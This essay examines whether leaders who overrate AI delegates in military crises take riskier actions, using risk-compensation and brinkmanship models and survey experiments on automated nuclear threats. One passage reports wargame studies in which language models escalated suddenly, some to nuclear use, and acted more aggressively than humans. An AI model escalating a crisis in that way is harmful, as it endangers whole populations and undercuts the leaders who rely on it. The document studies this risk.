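# Overconfidence in AI delegates and risk-taking by the leaders who rely on them

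## The argument and what would count as evidence for it

Governments already use artificial intelligence (AI) to collect and analyse intelligence, and Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect similar systems to inform decisions on whether to go to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats a common worry that leaders who overlook the limits of these systems will rely on them too heavily in a crisis. A related worry is that a leader who believes an AI system can keep a clash small may start clashes that she would otherwise avoid. This would not necessarily make catastrophe more likely, because the system may also make each clash safer.

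Suppose a prime minister must decide whether to send three frigates into waters that a nuclear-armed neighbour also claims. Her human staff estimate a one in twenty chance that the mission would lead to war, through a collision or a warning shot. She will accept at most one in fifty, so she keeps the ships in port. Now suppose she has an AI system that tracks both fleets, drafts her messages to the other capital and can order her captains to turn away. It has handled a dozen small incidents at sea without a shot being fired. She believes that with this system the chance of war is one in a hundred, so she sends the ships.

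The prime minister is the principal, meaning the person for whom someone or something else acts. The system is her AI delegate: it advises, negotiates or acts for her in a confrontation. The argument about her has four links:

1. The leader trusts the delegate to manage escalation.
2. Her trust lowers the danger that she sees in a confrontation.
3. Because she sees less danger, she enters riskier confrontations.
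4. The danger of catastrophe ends up higher than it would be with human staff.

If relying on the delegate carries a true 4 per cent chance of war, the delegate is slightly better than the staff but much worse than the prime minister thinks. Because she sails when she would otherwise have stayed home, her risk of war rises from almost nothing to 4 per cent. A bolder leader, who would have sailed on the staff's advice anyway, reduces the risk from 5 per cent to 4 by using the same delegate. The delegate's overall effect on the risk of war therefore depends heavily on how many crises are of the kind leaders would otherwise have avoided.

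### How each link could fail

Leaders may not trust the delegate. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan with a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and explained their likely consequences. The experts did not defer to it. They asked how it worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room. This counts somewhat against the argument, but the experts were not making decisions in a real crisis. One of them also compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. If that comparison holds, few junior analysts would contradict the AI.

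Trust may also change with time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a life cycle in which users first expect more of a technology than it can do and later, as it improves, may expect less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite research in which people over-relied more often on automation that was always highly accurate than on automation whose accuracy varied. The prime minister's dozen quiet incidents might encourage the same over-reliance, and she is using evidence about small incidents to judge a large one.

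Trusting a delegate may not make a leader see less danger. If the delegate estimates the chance of war at one in ten, trusting it will make her more cautious. The adversary may have a delegate too. Chivvis and Kavanagh's experts also considered a case in which China had removed humans from its decision-making, and they could no longer tell whether a person or a machine had chosen a given move. A leader in that position could reasonably conclude that the crisis had become more dangerous.

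Lower perceived danger also need not produce bolder conduct. A leader may accept the extra safety and do what she already planned, or cost, law, allies and voters may hold her back. But there is some reason to think that fear matters. According to Chatham House, Soviet and American leaders in the Cuban missile crisis reached a turning point only when each grew more worried about being unable to control escalation. If that worry is what stops leaders, a delegate that removes it would leave them freer to take risks. One crisis is weak evidence for a general claim, but it illustrates how the mechanism would work.

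The claim about net danger is the hardest to establish, and a study of face masks is a good template for testing it. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, had masked and unmasked testers ask pedestrians in Paris for directions while an observer recorded how close each pedestrian came. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a masked tester. They were also 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to rate the risk of infection as low, and those who did so because of the mask came 4 to 15 centimetres closer. The researchers then put these results into a model of contagion, assuming that a mask only halves the risk and using the largest credible effect on distance. The shorter distance never cancelled the mask's protection.

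People saw less danger and came closer, but the mask still left them safer. An argument about AI delegates could get three links right and fail in the same way. However, the testers approached the pedestrians whether or not they wore a mask, so the encounter was going to happen anyway. With the frigates, by contrast, the protective measure determines whether an encounter takes place.

### Why a faithful delegate can still fail

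None of this requires an AI system that disobeys. A faithful delegate does what its leader wants. Christiano (2018) defines an aligned AI in a similar way in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, as a system that is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. He specifies that this describes the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. A faithful delegate can therefore still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect.

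The prime minister wants escalation control, the ability to keep a conflict below a level of violence that she chooses. No delegate can supply that alone, because the other government also has a choice. It may want the collision, or it may be practising brinkmanship, pressing an adversary by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) discusses this using the economist Thomas Schelling's phrase, the "threat that leaves something to chance". If a delegate could remove the chance, the threat would lose its force, so a leader who sends ships as a threat needs some of the danger that she hopes her delegate will remove.

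Accidents can also happen, such as a jammed rudder or two automated systems reacting to each other in a way nobody planned. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists unpredictable interactions among AI systems as a technical risk, along with poor training data and adversary action against the systems. Data are a particular problem because the events that matter most are rare. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to use simulated data to train a system for detecting nuclear attack, and that an adversary might hack or spoof the system. Confrontations at sea between nuclear powers are less rare, but there are not many from which to learn how one turns into a war.

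The delegate itself can also make bad judgements. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that speed and lack of emotion, usually considered strengths of AI, may be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders often need to slow events down or imagine how things look to the opponent. It also reports that in an earlier wargame study, all five language models tested were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases nuclear. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that such models often responded more aggressively than humans in military simulations. These results date from 2024, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model would make the same error. But they show that a system can be bad at containing a crisis even if it has no goals of its own.

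### Overconfidence and its neighbours

The argument borrows from several literatures whose terms overlap, and evidence for one idea often gets used as evidence for another.

Political psychologists use "overconfidence" to mean consistently assigning too much certainty to one's own judgements. A traveller who is always sure of reaching the airport in time but misses one flight in four is overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) describes a widely held view that overconfident leaders are more prone to start military disasters, and a rival view that professional caution makes security officials underconfident. Overconfidence in the delegate means, more narrowly, believing that the delegate reduces danger more than it does. A leader could make this mistake even if she were modest about her own forecasts.

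Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or fail to act without its prompt, more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The system's users preferred to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was wrong. They trusted the system far too much, but this did not lead them to take up a more dangerous activity. Experiments on automation bias therefore bear mostly on whether leaders will trust an AI delegate, and much less on whether they will then start more conflicts. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

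The Paris pedestrians showed risk compensation, which means they took more risk because a protective measure made an activity seem safer. The extra risk may offset part or all of the safety gain, and the measure backfires only if the extra risk exceeds that gain. Aranguren and colleagues distinguish risk compensation from "risk homeostasis", a proposed psychological mechanism by which people act to restore a preferred level of perceived risk. Risk compensation can occur even if that theory is wrong.

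Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the consequences, as when a driver with full insurance takes a hire car down a rough track. Some authors treat it as another name for risk compensation, as *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening* does in a parenthesis. The difference matters here because moral hazard doesn't require a mistaken belief about the risk. The driver may know exactly how likely he is to break the axle. A prime minister could likewise see the danger accurately and still be reckless because her sailors would be the ones to die, and correcting her beliefs about the delegate would not help. Much the same is true of a moral buffer, where an intermediary or interface distances people from an act and weakens their sense of responsibility for it. Erskine and Miller raise this possibility when they write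 that leaders who attribute agency to AI systems may feel “off the moral hook”.

Real cases combine these mechanisms. In the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. He presumably overestimated what the car could do, which is overconfidence in the delegate. Relying on the software to monitor the road was automation bias, and watching a film at the wheel looks like risk compensation. Moral hazard explains little, since the driver bore the risk himself and was killed.

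### Accurate trust can also make a leader bolder

Trust is calibrated when it matches a system's reliability, and sometimes that means leaving the machine alone. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual correction makes a crash more likely.

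Even if the prime minister in the frigate example is right that the chance of war with the delegate is one in a hundred, she still sends the frigates out when she would otherwise have kept them in port, and the danger still rises from almost nothing to 1 per cent. She has judged the delegate correctly and used its safety to get something she wanted at a risk she accepted, though other people might not have been willing to bear that risk for her. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a version of this in cyber conflict, where a system that predicted an adversary's responses could prevent miscalculation but would also let each side “toe the line” just short of escalation.

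Riskier conduct alone does not prove overconfidence. If a study found that leaders with AI delegates sent more ships, that would support the claim that they take more risk. To show that they were overconfident, researchers would also need to record what the leaders believed about the delegate and compare that with what it could do. Overconfidence also does not always increase the danger. A bolder leader who would have sent the ships anyway can overestimate her delegate and still be safer with it.

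### Adviser, negotiator and executor

An AI delegate can act as an adviser, a negotiator or an executor, and a leader's trust means something different in each role. An adviser is usually a decision-support system, which analyses information and recommends options while a person decides. Trusting it means trusting its forecasts. A negotiator exchanges offers and signals with the other side, so trusting it means believing that it can read an opponent and find a way out that both governments will accept. An executor uses force within limits set in advance, so trusting it means believing that it will fire when, and only when, the leader would want it to.

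Erskine and Miller's account of AI in decisions to go to war covers advisers and automated self-defence, which is a kind of executor, but not negotiators. Most of the evidence concerns advisers, and much of that concerns choices about targets, which are very different from a prime minister's choice about whether to risk a war. AI may never fill the executor's role for nuclear weapons, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions on nuclear use. Findings about advisers apply only partly to the other roles. A leader can overrule bad advice before she sends ships, but she may have no time to overrule an automated response that takes seconds.

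### The comparison is with human staff

The argument needs evidence that compares AI delegates with the people who would otherwise do the work, rather than with perfect control. The human record is mixed. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was wrong. In 1988, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the Aegis combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that reading and shot the plane down. Human advisers can also embolden a leader rather than restrain her, so even an overrated delegate might reduce the danger if it replaces staff who were urging her to take risks.

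No direct evidence exists on heads of government. Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war speculative, though they think it is imminent, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says that the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically is lacking. The closest evidence comes from people such as the 236 West Point cadets surveyed by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who identified targets in a hypothetical task with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. A head of government has more experience than a cadet and more people around her to object. She may also have stronger political reasons to want advice that supports military action, which a survey of cadets cannot measure.

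## A model of one leader's choice of risk

The prime minister with three frigates could only send them or keep them in port. Most leaders have more options. They can send one ship or ten, hold them well offshore or steer them across the bows of the neighbour's ships, and leave them there for a day or a month. A small model shows how the danger of war might change when a leader with this freedom acquires an AI delegate. The model is purely illustrative, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than as estimates.

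The leader picks an intensity of confrontation, x. She gains B(x) from it, in concessions, prestige or votes. The probability of a disaster is qx, where q is the danger per unit of intensity, and a disaster costs her D. Her true expected payoff is therefore B(x) − qxD. But she does not observe q. She acts on a belief about it, b, and raises x until a little more confrontation would gain her exactly what she expects it to cost:

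B′(x) = bD

Here B′(x) is the extra gain from one more small unit of intensity. Her belief b determines the intensity she chooses, and q determines how dangerous that intensity is. Her trust in the delegate is calibrated if b equals q, and she is overconfident if b is below q. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) similarly compares the risk consumers perceive in a product with the true risk.

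The leader chooses x based on b, not q, so if a delegate halved q without her noticing, she would not change x and the risk would halve. Science Serving Society similarly argues that drivers can hardly react to side-guard beams in car doors, because most do not know the beams are there.

### Three shapes of gain

Suppose that with human staff q is 2 per cent, the leader knows this, and she chooses x = 1, so her risk of disaster is 2 per cent. Let D be 50, measured in the same units as her gains. Now she gets a delegate that truly halves q, to 1 per cent. She may believe this, or she may believe that it has cut q to a quarter of its old value, 0.5 per cent. Her next choice of x depends on how quickly the gains from confrontation run out.

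**Logarithmic gains.** If B = a ln x, every doubling of x adds the same amount. She chooses x = a/(bD), which makes the true risk (q/b)(a/D). If her belief is accurate, the risk is a/D, which is 2 per cent here whatever q is. Overconfidence multiplies that risk by q/b. Suppose the delegate halves the danger of each unit. If she judges this correctly, she doubles the number of units and the risk stays at 2 per cent. If she believes the delegate has cut the danger to a quarter, she quadruples the number of units, and the true risk rises to 4 per cent while she thinks it is still 2 per cent.

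If B = 2a√x, the gain from each further increase in confrontation shrinks more slowly. When her belief is accurate, the risk is a²/(qD²), which rises as q falls. Halving the danger leads her to quadruple x, so the risk doubles to 4 per cent even though she has made no mistake. If she also overrates the delegate, she raises x to 16 and the risk rises to 16 per cent.

**Gains that level off.** With B = ax − x²/2, the leader wants no more confrontation than x = a, even if it is perfectly safe. She chooses x = a − bD, so with an accurate belief her risk is q(a − qD). This is zero when q is high enough that she avoids confrontation altogether. As q falls, her risk rises to a peak at q = a/(2D), then falls. With a = 2, the peak is at q = 2 per cent, the level she had with her human staff. If she judges the delegate accurately, she raises x to 1.5 and her risk falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent. If she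 thinks it has cut the danger to a quarter, her risk is 1.75 per cent. Even if she thought it had eliminated the danger, she would stop at x = 2, and her risk would return to 2 per cent.

| Gains from confrontation | Human staff | Delegate, accurate belief | Delegate, overconfident belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | x = 1, risk 2% | x = 2, risk 2% | x = 4, risk 4% |
| Square-root | x = 1, risk 2% | x = 4, risk 4% | x = 16, risk 16% |
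| Levelling off | x = 1, risk 2% | x = 1.5, risk 1.5% | x = 1.75, risk 1.75% |

An accurately perceived safety gain lowers the risk only if x grows by a smaller factor than q falls. If the delegate halves q, for example, the risk falls only if she less than doubles x. Since B′(x) = qD, a 1 per cent fall in q raises x by about −B′/(xB″) per cent, where B″ is the rate at which B′ changes. This equals 1 for logarithmic gains and 2 for square-root gains. For gains that level off, it is (a − x)/x, which drops below 1 once x passes half of a.

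It is unclear which shape fits a real leader. If she wants a larger fishing quota, she has little use for a tenth frigate, so her gains probably level off. But every extra ship may help if she wants the neighbour to abandon its claim altogether. Nobody has measured B for a head of government, so the model cannot predict whether a good delegate would make her more or less dangerous.

Economists disagree about how easily a backfire can happen. Viscusi models how much care a person takes under a safety regulation. Better protection reduces care, but he concludes that the risk can end up higher than with no regulation only under strong restrictions on the model's mathematical functions. Square-root gains are such a restriction, though not an outlandish one. *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (Hause, 2006) derives exact conditions under which people's reactions outweigh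 the protection. It also finds that stronger risk aversion makes the reaction larger relative to the protection, so a leader who dreads war may not keep more of the safety her delegate gives her.

*A Theoretic Reappraisal of the Offsetting Behavior Hypothesis* (Neill 1993) is more hopeful. It argues that the way accidents arise may guarantee that regulation lowers the accident rate, whatever consumers are like. For a simple example in the leader's model, suppose that some of the danger doesn't depend on x, such as the danger of a collision between submarines on routine patrol, so that the total probability of disaster is c + qx. If a delegate lowers c, the leader has no reason to change x, because one more unit of confrontation adds as much danger as before, and so she keeps the entire gain in safety.

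### Peltzman's drivers

The best-known version of this reasoning is about cars. Engineers had estimated the benefit of seat belts and other devices by assuming that people would keep driving the same way. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman objected that drivers choose how to drive. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* quotes his description of the driver as trading the probability of death against "driving intensity", which covers speed, thrills and anything else a driver can get only by giving up some safety.

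LibreTexts gives a worked example of this. Intensity equals the car's safety features multiplied by accident risk, and the driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. At first he chooses a risk of 50 per cent, an unrealistically high figure that makes the graph readable. When the safety features double, he doubles his intensity, so the risk stays at 50 per cent. An engineer who assumed that his driving wouldn't change would have predicted 25 per cent. His choice of risk doesn't change because two effects cancel out. Any added risk now brings twice as much intensity, which tempts him to take more risk. But he is also better off, and he uses part of that gain to be safer.

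This model is almost the same as the leader's. If safety features are 1/q, then intensity is x and accident risk is qx. As with logarithmic gains, the offset is complete because the example uses a convenient formula for the driver's preferences. LibreTexts states that theory cannot settle how much offsetting to expect. Peltzman's claim that the offset was virtually complete on American roads rested on accident data, which other researchers have disputed.

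The seat belt case differs in one way that matters for AI delegates. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful but does little to prevent it, so it lowers D and leaves q alone. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman argues that regulation probably lowered the real cost of an accident and that drivers responded to this. In *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (2014), Hoy and Polborn distinguish technology that reduces the size of a loss from technology that reduces its probability, and show that the first kind always reduces the care an individual wants to take.

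In the leader's model, a lower D raises x without changing q, so the probability of a disaster can only go up. With logarithmic gains, halving D doubles that probability from 2 to 4 per cent. A delegate that a leader expects to keep a war small may therefore lead to more wars than one she expects to prevent them. The wars would be less destructive if she were right about the delegate, but as destructive as before if she were wrong.

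### Rational compensation and overconfidence

Peltzman's driver understands his car perfectly. Viscusi contrasts him with parents who think a safety cap makes a medicine bottle childproof, when it only makes the bottle harder to open. These parents become more careless than they would be if they knew the cap's limits. Viscusi concludes that a safety measure is more likely to backfire when people overestimate how much it protects them.

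The model splits the change in risk when the delegate replaces the staff into two parts. The first is the change that would have occurred if the leader had judged the delegate correctly. The second, due to overconfidence, is q multiplied by the extra intensity she chose because she overrated the delegate. With logarithmic gains, the first part is zero and overconfidence adds 2 percentage points. With square-root gains, risk would rise by 2 points even if the leader were accurate, and overconfidence adds another 12. Where gains level off, risk would fall by half a point if she were accurate, and overconfidence adds back a quarter of a point. Correcting the leader's belief could remove only the part due to overconfidence.

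An overconfident leader may still be glad she used her delegate. With logarithmic gains, going from x = 1 to x = 4 adds about 1.39 units of gain, and the extra 2 points of risk subtract 1 unit. By her own measure, she is about 0.39 units better off than with her staff. She would have done better still at x = 2, which adds about 0.69 units at no extra risk.

D measures only the leader's own loss from the disaster. Suppose a war would also cause everyone else a loss of 450 units. A leader with square-root gains and a perfectly accurate belief quadruples x, which gains her 2 units and raises her expected loss by 1 unit. Her decision is rational, but the same extra risk raises everyone else's expected loss by 9 units, which makes this a case of moral hazard. Drivers can also impose risks on others, such as pedestrians, though *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003) notes that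 studies disagree about whether safety rules have increased the harm to others.

A leader's choice depends only on the product bD, so leaders who take the same risk for different reasons would be hard to tell apart by watching them. Suppose one leader wrongly believes that the delegate has cut the danger to a quarter. Another knows that the delegate has only halved it, but working through a machine makes her feel half as responsible for a war, so her D drops from 50 to 25. Because bD is the same for both, they choose the same x and run the same risk. An accurate briefing on the delegate's abilities would restrain only the first leader.

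### How far the assumptions hold

The leader in the model can choose any x, but real leaders face limits, some of which help. If her parliament will not let her go above x = 1.5, a delegate that halves q lowers her risk from 2 per cent to at most 1.5 per cent, however much she overrates it. If the adversary starts the crisis and she has no say in its intensity, she keeps the full safety gain. But being limited to all or nothing, as with the frigates, can make things worse.

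She also knows her payoffs, and she holds a single belief about q. Uncertainty about q is easy to add, because in a one-off decision only her average estimate matters. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the delegate has quartered the danger, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will misread the crisis and make the danger ten times what it would be with her staff. Her average estimate of q is then 2.45 per cent, higher than with human staff, and with logarithmic gains she cuts x to about 0.8. Even a modest doubt about rare failures can therefore stop the delegate from making her bolder, so the danger comes from leaders who ignore that possibility.

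The damage from a disaster, D, need not be fixed either. *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a climber whose chalk helps her get higher, to a point where a fall could kill her. The example illustrates how safety measures can let an AI system grow more powerful before it first fails. A confrontation may work in the same way, since a war that starts among thirty warships will probably be bigger than one that starts between two. Suppose D grows in proportion to x and gains are logarithmic. If a delegate halves q and the leader perceives this correctly, the probability of war falls from 2 per cent to about 1.4. The delegate would look successful if judged by the number of wars, but any war would be about 41 per cent worse, so the expected loss would be unchanged.

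The model also does not let the leader affect q by taking more care. Hoy and Polborn point out that better brakes may give a driver more reason to pay attention, whereas rumble strips at the edge of the road may encourage tired drivers to skip a rest. Similarly, a delegate that gives a leader early warnings she can act on may encourage her to take more care, but one that promises to handle a crisis while she sleeps may encourage her to take less.

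The model's most serious simplification is that only one person decides. In Hoy and Polborn's model, each player's safety depends partly on the average care of everyone else, and a free improvement in safety technology can leave all of them worse off because each ignores the danger her own carelessness creates for the others. They assume that the players are identical and don't try to frighten each other. The government across the water may be trying to frighten the prime minister. It also chooses its own x, perhaps with its own delegate, and the prime minister's q depends on that choice.

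## Models and tests of brinkmanship with AI delegates

A leader who threatens to start a nuclear war with another nuclear power is also threatening to destroy her own country, so her opponent has little reason to believe her. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that she can instead make a "threat that leaves something to chance" by doing something smaller that might lead to war without her ever deciding to start one.

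Schelling illustrated brinkmanship with two mountaineers tied together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can step closer to the edge, where the ground might give way, and the more frightened one will back down. This achieves nothing if the other mountaineer can see that the ground is solid, so the danger has to be real or the adversary has to think it is. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), quote Schelling's condition that the uncertainty “must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control”. Schelling thought the purest real example was a fighter pilot buzzing another aircraft.

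### The most risk a leader will accept

Suppose a leader gains v if her adversary yields and loses D if there is a disaster. If she backs down, she gets nothing. If she stands firm, there is a probability r of disaster, and otherwise the adversary yields. Standing firm is worth (1 − r)v − rD to her, which is above zero only while r is below

r = v/(v + D)

With v = 1 and D = 49, this limit is 1/50, or 2 per cent. If the stake were worth three times as much to her, the limit would be 3/52, or about 5.8 per cent. The side that cares more about the stake can therefore bear more risk, which is why it tends to win in the standard theory.

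Now suppose that she escalates in steps, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, and that she fixes her 2 per cent limit in advance. The total risk of n steps is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. Four steps carry a risk of just under 2 per cent and a fifth would raise it to about 2.5 per cent, so she stops after four. If an AI delegate halves the danger of each step, she can take eight steps and the total is still just under 2 per cent, because the four extra steps offset the reduction in risk. If she takes eight steps in the mistaken belief that the delegate halves the danger, the total risk is about 3.9 per cent.

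In a real crisis, a leader judges each step afresh. Once she has survived four steps, their risk no longer counts, and the fifth adds only 0.5 per cent. Whether to take it depends on how likely it is to make the adversary yield. If a step has a chance q of causing disaster and otherwise a chance s of making him yield, it is worth taking when (1 − q)sv is greater than qD. At a danger of 0.5 per cent, s must be at least about 25 per cent. If the delegate halves the danger, about 12 per cent is enough.

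The delegate's effect depends on the adversary. If he has a 50 per cent chance of yielding at each step, the leader presses on with or without the delegate. Her total risk is q/(q + (1 − q)s), or about 1 per cent with human staff, and a delegate that actually halves the danger cuts this to 0.5 per cent. If he has only a 15 per cent chance of yielding at each step, she would back down at once on her staff's estimate, but with the delegate she keeps going until he yields or disaster strikes. Her total risk is then 1.6 per cent if the delegate is as good as she thinks and 3.2 per cent if it is no better than her staff. The added danger comes from contests she would not have entered without the delegate, as with the frigates that would otherwise have stayed in port.

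### When both sides adjust

So far, only one leader has changed her behaviour. If both governments adjust, even a real improvement in safety might disappear. A Center for Strategic and International Studies article on nuclear risk compensation quotes an extreme version of this claim, that "the risk of inadvertent escalation is independent of position, posture, command, control, and technology". The article credits the claim only to "game theoretic models" and does not name Nalebuff, but the claim closely fits the subtitle of his *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (1986), *The Neutrality of Escalation*, so he is a likely but unconfirmed source.

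Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, describes Nalebuff's model as a game of the war-of-attrition type, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. A bare-bones game of this kind shows how neutrality can arise. Both governments gain v if the other yields and lose D in a disaster. Disaster strikes at a rate of λ per day, and each government yields at a rate of y per day. In equilibrium each is indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer, so the expected gain from waiting, yv, equals the expected loss, λD. This makes y = λD/v. The crisis ends in disaster with probability

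λ/(λ + 2y) = v/(v + 2D)

The risk does not depend on the daily danger λ, because halving λ makes both governments wait twice as long. With v = 1 and D = 49, the risk is about 1 per cent.

This result depends on strong assumptions: both governments know λ, the danger is the only downside of waiting, and the crisis can end only in a concession or a disaster. If keeping ships at sea is also expensive, the two sides won't wait twice as long when the danger halves, and the total risk will fall. The game also begins with both sides already in the crisis, so it cannot show whether safer technology would lead to more crises.

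Overconfidence increases the risk of disaster instead of leaving it unchanged. If both governments wrongly believe that their delegates have halved the danger, they wait twice as long, and the risk rises from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent.

The CSIS article argues that efforts to reduce risk can still work, because leaders cannot exploit a safety measure they do not know about, and a slow bureaucracy may take a long time to exploit one it does know about. This helps less with an AI delegate, since a leader who relies on it to manage escalation knows she has it, although her adversary may not.

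### More force or less

These games leave out military strength. In a 2015 model by Powell, leaders who bring more military power to bear also raise the risk of escalation. The challenger brings less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. Powell also found that when extra power adds more risk, conflict becomes less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low ones, which political scientists call the stability–instability paradox. If the same logic holds in reverse, a delegate that reduces the risk added by extra power would lead to fewer small clashes and more large ones.

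Schram reaches a different conclusion by making nuclear danger depend on how long a war lasts. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. The war turns nuclear by accident at a rate n, and ends conventionally at a rate α/(p(1 − p)), where α is a constant. Lopsided wars end quickly because p(1 − p) is small when p is near 0 or 1. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

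n/(n + α/(p(1 − p)))

If n = 0.4 and α = 1, values chosen only for illustration, an evenly matched war has a 9.1 per cent chance of turning nuclear. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, this falls to 3.5 per cent. Nuclear danger can therefore encourage a government to use overwhelming force to end a war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising so decisively in 1956. That is hard to explain with Powell's model because more force always adds risk in that model.

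Schram lists automated launch decisions among the factors that raise n. A delegate that prevented accidents would lower n. In the example, halving n cuts the risk in an evenly matched war to 4.8 per cent, which suggests a large benefit. But the leader would also have less reason to avoid a long war or to end one quickly.

Lowering n would also change how many troops a defender needs to deter a challenger. When both sides value a territory highly, as NATO and the Soviet Union valued West Germany, fear of a terrible war often restrains the challenger. A delegate that made the war safer would weaken that fear, and the defender would need more troops to compensate. When both sides value the territory less, the challenger is more likely to doubt that the defender would fight at all. A safer war makes the defender more willing to fight, so it could deter with fewer troops. Both effects come from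 reversing Schram's results for rising nuclear danger.

The model assumes that only the defender can choose its forces and that both sides know each other's stakes. It also leaves for later research whether rapid decisions themselves cause escalation. That question matters a lot for AI, because a system that ends a war in two days could still make the war more dangerous if commanders had no time to notice a mistake.

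### A delegate that always stops short

The CSIS article points out that a deterrent cannot deter anything if it clearly will never be used. A delegate that everyone knows will back down has the same problem. Suppose the prime minister's system always orders her captains to turn away before a collision, and the neighbour knows this. His ships can then hold their course. To make him afraid again, she might switch the delegate off or escalate in a way it does not control.

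The two governments may disagree about the delegate, however. If only she believes that it will always stop in time, her ships frighten the neighbour as much as ever, and she can put pressure on him without feeling at risk herself. This works well if she is right, but he may respond to the danger he sees by putting his missiles on alert or firing first, and her delegate controls neither. If only he believes it, he will hold his course and wait for her ships to turn. Neither side will then turn if the delegate fails or if she has told her captains to ignore it.

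Overrating a delegate can even help a leader win. In the earlier example, the leader fixes a 2 per cent limit in advance, and here her adversary has the same limit. She thinks each step carries a danger of 0.25 per cent, while he correctly puts it at 0.5 per cent. He reaches his limit after four steps, but she is ready to take eight, so he yields. She wins at a total risk of about 2 per cent. Her mistake has added no danger to this crisis, though winning may encourage her to start another.

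If he has three times as much at stake, he can bear a risk of 5.8 per cent and will take up to eleven steps. Because she is overconfident, she now goes to eight steps before backing down with nothing, which raises the risk from 2 per cent to 3.9 per cent. If their stakes are equal and both overrate their delegates, they also go to eight steps. The more cautious side normally ends a crisis by giving in, so the danger grows most when neither side is cautious. A delegate may therefore look harmless, or even useful, until the other government gets one too.

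### Automated threats put to voters and MPs

A leader could also use a delegate to make backing down harder. A computer programmed to launch on a signal will do so even if that is suicidal, unless someone has programmed it not to. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argued that such automation could make a nuclear threat more believable, and tested the idea on members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs).

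The published version, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), sets its scenario in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected the NATO action. Both groups read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the order was real, and the second group also read that the agencies had confirmed that the system was on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should take part in the attack.

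The first study recruited 800 British citizens in September 2023. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20 per cent compared with 10.9 per cent). But 42 to 47 per cent of participants still supported crossing it. The automated threat did not make participants significantly more likely to see Russia as a threat or to want more military spending, perhaps because both threats were already so alarming.

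The wording may have exaggerated the difference, since it stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, dropped that statement. In October 2024, a third study gave 117 MPs both versions in random order. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article by Schwartz and Horowitz, reports that automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch, and MPs 9 points more likely to support backing down.

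However, the MPs did not on average find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they can with a person. The 2025 version adds that the public expected more accidental launches under automation, but the MPs did not. Without a clear difference in either belief, it is harder to say why the MPs backed down. The sample was also small, and each MP could see what differed between the two versions.

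The experiments are good evidence that taking a human out of the decision can put some pressure on the other side. They do not test whether the leader who owns the system feels safer or takes more risks. A real adversary would also have less clear intelligence than the experiments provided. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a government is unlikely to share the code that would prove its system is automatic, and that it has a reason to bluff if the claim alone brings an advantage. A leader who wanted both pressure and control might announce that she could not stop her system while secretly keeping a way to do so. This would be safer than real automation, but the threat would weaken if anyone found out.

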